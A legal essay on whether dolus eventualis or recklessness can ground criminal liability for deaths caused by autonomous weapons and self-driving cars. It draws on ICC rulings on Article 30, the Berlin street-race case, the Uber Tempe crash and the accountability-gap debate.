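# Dolus eventualis and recklessness as grounds for liability over autonomous weapons and vehicles

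## What the two standards mean, and how the International Criminal Court reads Article 30

Dolus eventualis and recklessness are forms of mens rea, the mental state that a crime requires. Both apply to someone who knowingly risks another person's life. Civil-law systems such as Germany's use dolus eventualis and treat it as a kind of intent. Recklessness is its nearest equivalent in common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, where it ranks below intent.

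The difference matters for self-driving vehicles and for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. The people who build and launch such machines rarely want a bystander dead, but they often know that one may die. For war crimes, the main text is Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The court's judges at first disagreed about whether Article 30 covers this kind of risk-taking, but have since settled that it does not.

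### The ladder of mental states

Suppose a soldier releases a drone that finds and strikes trucks by itself. He sends it to a depot beside a public footpath, knowing it may hit a passer-by, and it kills one. How guilty he is depends on his state of mind.

Someone who acts because he wants a passer-by dead has direct intent in the first degree, however unlikely the death is. Badar (2009), in *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute*, quotes the US Supreme Court as saying that someone who consciously desires a result acts purposefully "whatever the likelihood of that result happening".

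Direct intent in the second degree does not require a wish to cause the result. Suppose a soldier wants only to destroy a truck but can see a mechanic lying underneath it. A successful strike is practically certain to kill the mechanic, so the death counts as intended in law. Badar gives the example of a soldier who destroys a building that he knows has civilians inside, without wishing to kill them.

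Dolus eventualis starts where that certainty ends. The path is usually empty, the drone's software occasionally takes a handcart for a truck, and the soldier knows both things. He thinks it over and launches anyway: if somebody dies, that is the price of the truck. The headnote to the Bundesgerichtshof's *BGH 2 StR 304/19* (2020), a homicide ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, contains the standard test, which has two parts:

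- **Knowing.** The person recognises death as a possible and not entirely remote consequence of the act.
- **Willing.** The person approves of the death or, for the sake of the aim pursued, is at least reconciled to it.

"Approves" is slightly misleading here, because the person may be indifferent to the death or even find it unwelcome. A soldier who would much prefer the path to stay empty still meets the test if he has reconciled himself to the possibility that someone will use it and die.

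Trial courts must establish both parts in every case. In a decision published in HRRS, an online journal of German criminal case law, federal judges rejected a conviction for attempted manslaughter because the trial court had not adequately shown intent (1 StR 222/19). Judges infer acceptance from outward facts because they cannot observe a defendant's thoughts, and a ruling in the legal database Omnilex (2018) treats extreme danger as a strong sign of acceptance.

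German judges distinguish dolus eventualis from conscious negligence, as in an August 2020 decision reproduced by Omnilex (2020). A consciously negligent soldier sees the same risk as one acting with dolus eventualis but seriously trusts that it will not happen, perhaps because he has watched the drone ignore pedestrians in twenty trials. Because of that trust, German law treats a resulting death as a negligent killing rather than an intentional one.

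American law uses a different test. Under section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute completed in 1962, a person is reckless who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that the harm will result (UMKC School of Law, *Model Penal Code*). The disregard must also be a serious lapse, or, in Oregon's similar definition, a "gross deviation from the standard of care" (Oregon Department of Justice, 2025).

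To be reckless, a person must take a risk that is unjustifiable as well as substantial. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's chief drafter, who says that a surgeon may take even a substantial risk without being reckless if the operation serves a proper purpose. In the soldier's case, the truck's military value would bear on whether the risk was justified.

Under the American definition, recklessness does not depend on whether the soldier accepts the death. Suppose he knows that the drone goes wrong near people about once in fifty launches. He could wait for nightfall, when the path is empty, but he launches at noon because he sincerely believes that nothing will happen this time. He is reckless, but he does not have dolus eventualis. (If he were so confident that he no longer saw any risk, he would not be reckless either, because recklessness requires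 consciously disregarding a risk.) Conversely, a soldier who is indifferent to a very small chance of killing someone may satisfy the German test, which requires only a possibility that is "not entirely remote", although an American court might not call the risk substantial. In most realistic cases, though, recklessness is the wider standard.

This difference matters a great deal in practice, because people who deploy a machine usually trust it. Someone who sincerely believed the machine would not cause harm is not liable under a standard that requires acceptance of the risk, but may still be liable under a recklessness standard.

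### "Will occur in the ordinary course of events"

Article 30 makes a person criminally responsible "only if the material elements are committed with intent and knowledge". A person intends conduct if he or she "means to engage in the conduct", as the soldier did when he launched the drone. A person intends a consequence, such as a death, if he or she either means to cause it or is "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". The definition of knowledge repeats this phrase. The soldier did not mean to kill the passer-by, so his liability depends on whether someone who thinks that a death *may* happen is aware that it *will*.

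The International Criminal Court first read Article 30 in the prosecution's favour. In January 2007 a pre-trial chamber, the panel that decides whether a case goes to trial, held that the article covers dolus eventualis. It was confirming charges that Thomas Lubanga, who led an armed group in Ituri, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had recruited children under fifteen and used them in combat. The pre-trial judges argued that Article 30 requires an element of will because it demands both intent and knowledge. In paragraph 352 of their decision, they found that element in both degrees of direct intent, and also in a person who sees a risk and accepts the outcome "by reconciling himself or herself with it or consenting to it". The trial judges later quoted this reasoning in the court's *Judgment pursuant to Article 74 of the Statute* (2012).

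They then split dolus eventualis by the size of the risk. If the risk was substantial, a court could infer acceptance from the fact that the suspect went ahead. If the risk was low, the suspect must have "clearly or expressly accepted" the possible result. On this reading, the court could have held the soldier who shrugged at the footpath liable.

The argument shows that dolus eventualis contains an element of will, but not that it is the kind of will Article 30 describes. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence only if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen, and someone who is reconciled to a possible death meets neither condition. Badar defended the result on broader grounds. He surveyed legal systems that recognise dolus eventualis, concluded that it is an independent basis for intentional crimes, and proposed including it in the Article 30 standard. That is a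 good reason to want the wider rule, and it would be a good reason to read the rule into a statute that left "intent" undefined, but the Rome Statute defines the term.

The same pre-trial chamber avoided the question in September 2008, when it confirmed charges against Germain Katanga, another alleged militia commander from Ituri. According to Badar, Katanga's lawyers still sought leave to appeal because they worried that dolus eventualis might be introduced indirectly.

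A different pre-trial chamber rejected the 2007 reading in the International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009). The suspect was Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had fought in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. In paragraph 360 the judges held that Article 30 covers neither dolus eventualis nor recklessness "or any lower form of culpability". They treated the two concepts as roughly equivalent, but this did not affect the outcome because both involve foreseeing a result only as a possibility.

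The judges argued mainly from the wording of Article 30. They read "will occur", together with "in the ordinary course of events", as indicating something close to certainty. They called this standard "virtual certainty" and defined it in paragraph 362 as meaning that the consequence will follow "barring an unforeseen or unexpected intervention". Their authorities included two English murder cases, Nedrick and Woollin. They also argued that the drafters could have written "may occur" or "might occur" if they had wanted dolus eventualis. This argument is hard to answer, because the 2007 reading in effect requires "will" to mean "may", and judges must construe the definitions of crimes strictly under Article 22 of the Statute.

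The judges' second argument, in paragraphs 364 to 368, was based on the drafting history. A 1996 compilation of proposals contained the present wording on consequences and, two paragraphs later, a bracketed definition of recklessness, with a note that "recklessness and dolus eventualis should be further considered". Later drafts dropped dolus eventualis but kept the recklessness paragraph until the Rome conference, where a working group deleted it. The judges concluded that the negotiators had rejected both concepts. They also concluded that the negotiators could not have thought "will occur" already expressed either one, since the draft dealt with recklessness separately.

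This evidence is good, but a little weaker than the judges made it out to be. The 1996 note would have limited the definition of recklessness to crimes for which the Statute expressly allowed it. The negotiators then wrote a list of crimes that did not include the word "reckless", so they may have cut the definition simply because it had no use. It is even less clear why they dropped dolus eventualis, because nobody recorded a reason. But the note also stated the general rule that crimes "must be committed intentionally and knowingly" and kept recklessness outside it, which was enough to support the Bemba judges' conclusion.

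Applying the new standard, the judges found that Bemba lacked the state of mind of a joint perpetrator. The case against him went forward on command responsibility, a superior's liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.

### From Bemba to the Lubanga appeal

When Lubanga's trial ended in March 2012, the trial judges followed the Bemba decision rather than the chamber that had sent them the case. In paragraph 1011 of their judgment, they relied on the same contrast between "will occur" and "may occur". In the next paragraph, a majority reasoned that nobody can know the future, so awareness of a future consequence always involves "possibility", "probability" and "risk". They required nothing less than awareness that the consequence will occur, but added that "a low risk will not be sufficient", which leaves unclear whether a high risk would be.

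In its March 2014 trial judgment in Katanga, the International Criminal Court (2014, paras 775 to 777) adopted the findings in Bemba and described the standard as "near but not absolute certainty". It must be "nigh on impossible" for the person acting to imagine that the consequence will not follow.

Lubanga had meanwhile appealed, arguing that the word "risk" brought dolus eventualis into his conviction. The prosecution denied that second-degree intent requires virtual certainty. In its appeal judgment of December 2014, the International Criminal Court rejected the prosecution's view. The appeal judges repeated in paragraph 447 that Article 30 says "will", not "may" or "could", found the same certainty in the French text, and concluded that "the standard for the foreseeability of events is virtual certainty". The standard is not absolute certainty, because nobody can have that about the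 future. The judges called the trial majority's language "confusing" and said it should have avoided the word "risk", but they upheld the conviction because the trial judges had in substance required awareness that the crimes would occur.

An appeal judgment carries more weight than the earlier rulings, and commentators regard the point as settled. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, treats the exclusion of dolus eventualis and recklessness as a central obstacle to prosecutions over autonomous weapons. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, still cites Bemba and Lubanga for the court's strict standard, and expects the certainty it requires to be hard to prove where a machine departs from its expected behaviour.

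The standard also fits machines badly for another reason. In the textbook cases of second-degree intent, the unwanted death comes with success, as when a bomb destroys a building and kills the people inside. The passer-by on the footpath dies because the drone fails, so the soldier can nearly always picture the drone working as he hopes and nobody on the path being hurt. The exception is a machine whose failure is predictable. Coco reports the argument that someone who trains a system for one environment and deploys it in another, where it predictably fails, does know what will happen in the ordinary course of events.

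The number of launches a commander approves may also matter. In Lubanga's case, the International Criminal Court asked whether carrying out a common plan was virtually certain to lead to the crimes. The plan was to build an effective army, which is not a crime in itself, but children were already being recruited when Lubanga and his associates made the plan, and they carried it out over a long period. For the drone that goes wrong once in fifty launches, a single launch is far from virtually certain to kill a bystander. But if each error kills someone and the launches are independent, a commander who approves two hundred of them faces a 98% chance of at least one such death (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). It is unclear whether judges would combine risks in this way. Lubanga's case concerned several people with a common plan, and recruiting a child is always a crime, whereas the death of a bystander in war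 is not always one.

English courts treat "wilful blindness" as knowledge, so a person who suspects the truth but declines to check, in order to be able to deny it later, counts as knowing it. Badar regarded it as unsettled whether Article 30 covers wilful blindness. He also insisted on a narrow version, because any looser one would amount to recklessness. Under the narrow version, a commander who refuses to open a weapon's test report might count as knowing its contents, but only if he was already almost certain what they were.

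### "Unless otherwise provided"

All of these rulings concern the default standard in Article 30, which opens with the words "Unless otherwise provided". A lower standard can therefore apply where another rule sets one, and the current dispute is over which rules count.

On the narrow view, only the Statute and the Elements of Crimes, the court's official list of the ingredients of each offence, can set a lower mental standard than Article 30. The International Criminal Court took this view in paragraph 353 of the Bemba decision, and the Katanga trial judges repeated it. Both documents contain some lower standards. Military commanders are liable for crimes by their forces that they "should have known" about, and Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, points out that civilian superiors are liable if they "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" such crimes, which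 is close to recklessness. For the recruitment of children, the Elements require only that the perpetrator "knew or should have known" the child's age. But none of these exceptions lowers the standard for a person who causes a death directly.

The wider view also takes customary international law and other treaties into account. In *Requirement of Mens Rea for War Crimes*, Ramírez García de León (2021) describes this reading and its main weakness, which is that it does not explain why the negotiators considered recklessness and then dropped it. He concludes that nothing in Article 30 prevents the court from trying war crimes committed recklessly, but he expects it to limit itself to the worst offenders, who acted with intent and knowledge.

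The most promising argument falls between the two views and rests on the word "wilful". The Statute lists "wilful killing" as a war crime, in language taken from the Geneva Conventions of 1949. In rulings collected by the Case Matrix Network, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person commits that crime by inflicting serious injury "in reckless disregard of human life". If "wilful" has the same meaning in the Statute, then the Statute itself provides otherwise, as even the narrow view requires. Ramírez García de León disagrees, arguing that the drafters kept such words out of respect for the older treaties and did not mean to create a special mental element. One could reply that the drafters probably meant to keep the words' meaning too.

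The tribunal's rulings do not settle what that meaning was when the negotiators adopted the Statute in July 1998, because the earliest ruling in the collection dates from that November. A 1987 Red Cross commentary is better evidence. As Coco notes, it treated recklessness as wilful in the related crime of attacking civilians. However, it defined recklessness as the attitude of someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening", which is dolus eventualis under a common-law name. A court that followed the commentary could convict the soldier who was reconciled to a death on the footpath, but not the one who sincerely trusted that the path would stay clear.

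## Two road deaths: the Berlin street race and the Uber test car in Tempe

In dangerous driving cases, as with the soldier's drone, the question is whether the person accepted that somebody might die or trusted that nobody would. German courts spent almost seven years on that question after a street race in Berlin, in which the defendant was driving an ordinary car. In Tempe, Arizona, a computer was driving, so prosecutors first had to work out whose state of mind mattered.

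### The race in Berlin

Shortly after midnight on 1 February 2016, two men pulled up side by side at a red light on the Kurfürstendamm, one of Berlin's main streets, and agreed to race. The court records call them H. and N. The race ended at a junction where the light was red. According to *Developments in German Criminal Law*, an advertising column and a building blocked H.'s view of the side street. He drove into the junction at 160 to 170 km/h, more than three times the speed limit, and hit a car that was crossing on green. Its driver died at the scene.

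In February 2017 the Berlin regional court convicted both drivers of murder and sentenced them to life in prison. Murder in German law is an intentional killing with an aggravating feature, such as base motives, and dolus eventualis counts as intent.

The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) quashed both convictions in March 2018, partly because, on the trial judges' findings, the men formed their intent too late to affect the outcome (BGH, 2018). The trial judges had found that the men accepted a possible death "at the latest now", meaning as they entered the junction, but also that by then it was too late to avoid the collision. The BGH held that a person kills intentionally only if, after forming the intent, he still does something that causes the death or fails to do something required of him that would have prevented it.

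At the retrial, a new panel of judges found that H. had made his decision earlier, while he could still brake. Coming out of a bend, he saw the red light about 250 metres ahead and pushed the accelerator to the floor. He knew there was still traffic about, and that he would see a crossing car only when it was too late to react. The federal judges upheld his murder conviction in BGH (2020).

The Federal Court of Justice quashed N.'s conviction a second time. N.'s car had not hit the victim's, so the trial court could convict him of murder only if he and H. had jointly decided to risk killing someone. Agreeing to race was not enough. The trial court had also failed to establish that H. could still have braked when N. supposedly joined in the decision, about 90 metres before the crash. The ruling would make it hard to convict a whole engineering team, because agreeing to build a machine does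 not amount to agreeing to accept the deaths it may cause, even if one member of the team has privately accepted them.

### Danger to the driver as evidence

In 2018 the BGH also objected to how the trial judges had treated the danger to the drivers themselves. A driver who knows that a crash could kill him has a strong reason to avoid one. If he goes ahead anyway, he may well trust that there will be no crash, and that trust points to conscious negligence. The trial judges had dismissed this argument, reasoning that people who drive such cars feel as safe as in a tank or a castle. The BGH replied that no such general rule exists. It added that this reasoning contradicted the trial judges' own finding that the men accepted possibly fatal injuries to N.'s passenger, who was sitting next to him.

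The weight of this evidence depends on the vehicle and on what the driver might hit. On the day of the first Berlin ruling, the same federal judges decided the case of a motorcyclist who had killed a pedestrian crossing against a red light. He had ridden at up to 150 km/h where the limit was 50 (Safferling 2018, *Der Motorrad Raser*). The judges upheld his conviction for negligent homicide and rejected the prosecution's appeal (BGH 2018, *Fahrlässige Tötung im Straßenverkehr*). Because a motorcyclist has little protection in a collision, it is easier to believe that he trusted he would avoid one.

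Even serious danger to the driver does not rule out intent. *Mord im Straßenverkehr* (Safferling 2019) describes the first speeding case in which the BGH upheld a murder conviction. The driver cared more about a chance of escape than about certain survival. When someone is prepared to die, his taking the risk does not show that he expects things to end well.

The outcome of H.'s retrial depended on what he had expected to happen to himself in a crash. He foresaw the front of his car striking the less protected side of a crossing car, and he expected only light injuries because his car had airbags and other modern safety features. He was not wearing a seat belt, but he never wore one. The BGH accepted this reasoning in 2020 and added that only the kind of crash that the driver foresaw and that then occurred counts. Even if H. trusted that he would not hit a lorry, which would have been far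 more dangerous for him, this would not show whether he accepted hitting a car.

According to BVerfG (2022), a decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, his lawyers also argued that he could not have accepted a crash because he wanted to win the race and a crash would lose it. The BGH answered that H. had raised the risk to the maximum for a chance of winning, and that the trial judges could conclude he was indifferent to everything else. H. also believed he was an exceptional driver who could always stop or swerve in time. The judges saw no basis for that confidence at a junction he could not see into. By accelerating towards it, he had knowingly given up control over what happened.

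The Constitutional Court refused to hear H.'s complaint in December 2022. It held that the test for intent is certain enough for criminal law, while acknowledging that some legal scholars criticise it and that its limits are somewhat unclear. One of H.'s statements illustrates this. He told a traffic psychologist that he avoided running the red light at that junction by day but took the risk at night. This shows that he knew of the risk, but it is also consistent with a sincere belief that the road would be clear at night. The strongest point against him is that he knew he could not see what was coming.

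### When the person responsible is somewhere else

A remote operator or a programmer is in no physical danger, so a court lacks one piece of evidence that the person trusted in a good outcome. That helps the prosecution, but it does not prove that the person accepted the harm. Many people who are in no danger sincerely believe that their work will hurt nobody. They may also have other reasons to want the machine to work, such as their jobs or the company's survival. The Berlin judges gave little weight to H.'s comparable interest in finishing the race, though he had taken an extreme risk to win it.

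The remark about letting events out of one's hands is harder to apply to people who deploy autonomous machines, because such machines are built to act without direct human control. Taken literally, it would mean that nobody who launches one can seriously trust in a good outcome. But an operator's trust in the machine may be based on testing, whereas H. could rely only on his own reflexes, which he knew would be useless. A court would therefore want to see the test results, the incident reports and any warnings that reached the operator. Twenty clean trials near pedestrians would support the soldier's claim that he trusted his drone, but an unanswered memo about handcarts would weaken it.

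The timing rule also works differently for a programmer. H. had a few seconds to brake, but a programmer may finish her work years before anyone dies. If she discovers a lethal defect only after release, she did not have intent when she wrote the code. But the 2018 ruling also covers a failure to do what the law requires. If she has a legal duty to act and can still disable or update the machine, she can form the intent and commit the crime then. If the machine is a weapon that nobody can recall, she can no longer intervene after launch.

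### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data. The sequence below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

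| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detected her; the system predicted no conflict |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Unknown object or vehicle, alternating | The system predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Same predictions |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | She was partly in the car's lane; the system planned to steer around her |
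| 1.2 | Bicycle | Steering around her was no longer possible; the system held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded and the system planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its design also did not account for jaywalkers. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

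Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would set off violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not just to make it less severe. Uber also had the Volvo's own emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's self-driving system was in control, partly because the two radar systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on and its sensors working perfectly. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

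All of this left Vasquez to respond to the emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and did not look up until about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

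The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. Complacency is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop checking it. The research the NTSB reviewed suggests that the more reliable a system is, the less well people monitor it. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

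The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That shows the problem could be fixed, but not that anyone at Uber had understood it before the crash.

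### The charges

Prosecutors dropped the criminal investigation of Uber in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Under Arizona's criminal code, a person commits negligent homicide by causing a death through a gross failure to perceive a serious risk. Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury, and Arizona defines recklessness much as the Model Penal Code does, as consciously disregarding the risk. Vasquez therefore admitted a more culpable state of mind than the original charge of negligent homicide required, but for an offence that does not require a death. Recklessly causing a death is manslaughter in Arizona, which prosecutors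 did not charge. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether she had been aware of the risk.

Complacency makes it hard to prove that a driver was aware of the risk. Vasquez had learned in training to watch the road, which suggests that she knew why it mattered. But a driver who has grown used to a reliable machine may stop thinking about the danger, which makes her negligent rather than reckless. Dolus eventualis would have been even harder to establish. Unlike H., who had nothing to rely on at the junction, Vasquez could rely on 73 completed runs, and nothing suggests that she was reconciled to killing a pedestrian.

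The evidence that Uber was reckless was mixed. The company knew about jaywalkers, because its drivers occasionally met them and their training covered them. It also chose to delay the braking and to switch off Volvo's system. A prosecutor could have called that a conscious disregard of risk, and Uber could have replied that it was relying on an alert human to step in. The NTSB concluded that Uber "did not adequately recognize the risk of automation complacency", which weakened that safeguard. Failing to recognize a risk is closer to negligence than to recklessness. To convict an individual manager or engineer, a prosecutor would also have had to show that this person knew enough of these facts.

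### Programmers

In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, a chapter on the criminal responsibility of programmers of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, Bo describes the Tempe prosecutions as typical in singling out the user. Both kinds of machine depend on software that recognises objects, and both can kill people whom nobody meant to kill. But only the weapons are built to kill, and the law that applies is also different. A road death usually raises a question of manslaughter or negligent homicide under national law, while a death in an armed conflict may raise a question of war crimes.

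Bo treats causation as the central difficulty, because a programmer works long before the death and far away from it, and other people make decisions in between. Bo's proposed threshold requires that the programmer could have understood and foreseen the risk, and that the risk that materialised fell within the programmer's "functional obligations", roughly the job he or she had to do. The programmer may be criminally responsible if the machine misidentifies an object because the algorithm was inadequately designed. But if the cause is mislabelled training data, Bo says the programmer arguably could not have foreseen the risk and did not control what the car did.

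On this test, the programmers in the Tempe case seem more exposed to liability than the absence of charges suggests. The software lost track of Herzberg because of how Uber had designed it to handle changing classifications, and the designers had not allowed for jaywalkers. Vasquez's inattention came between the design and the death, but it was predictable, because the design needed a human to take over and research had long shown that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines.

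Bo's distinction between design and data is less convincing as a general rule. Labelling errors are a familiar problem in machine learning, so a programmer can foresee that some will occur without knowing which ones. Whether that foresight is enough for liability should depend on whether checking the data was part of the programmer's job and on how dangerous an error would be. Mislabelling a handcart is more dangerous in training data for a drone that attacks trucks than for a car that only has to avoid obstacles.

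Foreseeability can connect a programmer to a death and support a charge of negligence, but it does not show that the programmer actually saw the risk, let alone accepted it. Even acceptance would normally not be enough for a war crime under Article 30.

### Two ways round the problem of intent

One alternative is to punish the company through a civil court. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, after its driver reached for a phone he had dropped. The Tesla hit a parked car and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

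Florida allows punitive damages for gross negligence, which its statute defines as conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to "a conscious disregard or indifference" to other people's safety. That definition is close to criminal recklessness, but the claimants need only clear and convincing evidence, a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. However, the company pays the damages and nobody is convicted.

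Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, although the immunity can end if he or she ignores a request to take over. It would not have protected Vasquez, whose experimental car needed constant watching. The Act also makes it an offence for the companies behind these vehicles to withhold safety information or to give false or misleading safety information, with a more serious offence where a death or serious injury follows. Prosecutors can then concentrate on what the company knew and told the regulator, without having to show that anyone accepted a death. But a manufacturer that knowingly takes a risk does not commit these offences if it reports the danger honestly and sells the car anyway.

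## The accountability-gap debate: Human Rights Watch, Crootof, Chengeta and Bo

A civil suit like the one Tesla lost would probably fail against an army. Human Rights Watch pointed out in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that US law bars most claims over the military's choice of weapons, combat operations and acts abroad, and that contractors share much of this protection. After the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American courts would not let the passengers' heirs sue.

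Human Rights Watch argued that criminal law also fails, leaving an accountability gap in which an autonomous weapon can cause unlawful harm for which no person can be held responsible. Lawyers have disputed the size of the gap ever since, and it depends in large part on whether knowingly taking a risk is enough for a war crime.

### Human Rights Watch's argument for a ban

Human Rights Watch was writing about weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. It included weapons with a human supervisor who has too little influence to matter. Its argument about direct responsibility has three premises:

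1. The machine cannot be guilty, because it has no intentions and international courts try only human beings.
2. The person who deployed it is guilty only if he meant to commit a crime with it, such as wilfully killing civilians.
3. The machine can attack civilians although nobody intended or foresaw it.

If all three hold, nobody is directly responsible for such an attack.

The second premise is the weak one, because it leaves out people who foresaw that the weapon might kill civilians and launched it anyway. Human Rights Watch discusses intent in its chapter on criminal law and negligence in its chapter on civil law, but never asks whether dolus eventualis or recklessness could support a conviction. It mentions recklessness only in the civil chapter, where a hypothetical claimant sues an army for recklessly using a weapon "prone to violations of international humanitarian law". If recklessness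 were enough for a war crime, a prosecutor could charge the officer who knowingly approved that use.

Suppose the truck-hunting drone has already hit three handcarts, and the commander has read the reports. If he sends it out again beside a busy footpath for no good reason, he is reckless. If he has also reconciled himself to another death, he has dolus eventualis. Under either standard, Human Rights Watch's argument then covers only the strikes that came before the reports. It has a good point about those, because a human soldier who murders someone is guilty from the first shot, whereas a machine could make several unlawful attacks before anyone had reason to stop it.

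The omission matters less at the International Criminal Court, which reads Article 30 as excluding both dolus eventualis and recklessness. Human Rights Watch's conclusion is therefore roughly right there, although the organization did not give this reason for it.

### Can a commander answer for a machine?

Human Rights Watch also considered command responsibility, and gave four reasons why it would usually fail.

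One objection to using command responsibility is that a superior answers only for a subordinate's crime, and a machine cannot commit one. Spadaro likewise argues that the doctrine presupposes a relationship between individuals, and that controlling a subordinate differs from controlling a weapon. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) disagrees and would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" for which commanders can and should answer. That looks more like a proposal to extend the doctrine than a description of it, since Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders liable for crimes committed by their forces.

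However, the commander usually also has a human subordinate, the operator. Lowering the standard for convicting operators to recklessness would also widen commanders' liability, because the operator's reckless act could then be the underlying crime that command responsibility requires.

The second reason concerns knowledge. Human Rights Watch applied the Yugoslavia tribunal's test, under which a commander has "reason to know" of a crime only after receiving information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. The organization asked whether one robot's error would alert a commander to the risk of similar errors by every robot of the same model, or whether mistaking a civilian for a fighter would give warning of a disproportionate attack.

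Article 28, with its "should have known" standard, is stricter on military commanders than the tribunal's test. In the 2009 Bemba decision, the judges read those words as imposing an active duty to find out, whatever information the commander already had. Human Rights Watch uses the phrase in its summary, but its detailed analysis applies the tribunal's test and cites Article 28 only in a footnote. A commander who never asked for the drone's test results has a much better defence under the tribunal's test than under Article 28.

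Human Rights Watch's remaining reasons are that a commander cannot punish a machine, may be unable to stop it in time, and so lacks effective control over it. The organization concedes in another footnote that the commander can decline to launch the weapon, but replies that holding it back when no crime was foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it. That reply does not apply to a commander who could foresee the crime, so much of the objection about control depends on what the commander knew or should have known.

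Human Rights Watch concluded from this that states should ban fully autonomous weapons. McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, doubts the gap argument. In her view, criminal law should not be used to fix humanitarian law (the rules on how armies may fight) indirectly, and states could amend criminal law if a gap did appear. She seems right that a gap in liability is primarily a reason to change the rules on liability. Human Rights Watch has better arguments for a ban, such as its doubt that machines can reliably tell civilians from fighters.

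### Crootof and Chengeta: violations without a guilty person

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) argues that war crimes require "wilful" conduct, which covers both intent and recklessness. She therefore sees an easy case for liability when someone recklessly deploys a weapon in a city and it cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. She finds liability harder to assign when nobody was even reckless, as in her hypothetical of a marine weapon that patrols a set area for enemy warships and torpedoes a cruise ship.

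Crootof thinks accidents with autonomous weapons are inevitable, relying on "normal accident" theory, which holds that complex systems with tightly connected parts will eventually fail, however careful their operators are. She argues that a weapon's general capacity for surprise does not count as a warning, because otherwise commanders would always be on notice that their human soldiers might commit crimes. This answers the objection that anyone who knows complex systems eventually fail takes a conscious risk with every launch. Knowing that complex machines sometimes fail is not enough to show that a risk is substantial or unjustified, though knowing that a particular drone goes wrong near people once in fifty launches may be enough to show both.

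Prosecuting people for negligence would cover more of the hard cases, and there are precedents. In 1921 a German court convicted an officer of causing death through culpable negligence after he passed on an order to kill wounded enemies, wrongly believing that a superior had given it. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. Crootof opposes the idea because fatal accidents are so common in war that "every commander would be a war criminal". That seems exaggerated, because a standard of gross negligence would not make every accident a crime, and Crootof says that tribunals already apply something close to it in cases of command responsibility.

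Crootof proposes that states pay compensation under strict liability, which does not depend on fault. She uses the term "war torts" for serious violations of humanitarian law that make a state responsible, and one act could be both a war tort and a war crime. Human Rights Watch had already rejected no-fault compensation as a substitute for accountability because it assigns no blame. This objection is weak in the cruise ship case, where nobody may deserve blame, but stronger for a reckless launch. Crootof herself endorses the distinction that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits", and if prosecutors cannot hold the officer criminally liable, the state can take the same risk again as long as it pays compensation.

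Crootof also treats Article 30 as another version of the wilfulness standard. The International Criminal Court's rulings do not support that, so reckless deployment in a city, which she considers an easy case, would be hard to prosecute there. The accountability gap at that court therefore includes many people who knew what they were risking, as well as the blameless people she had in mind.

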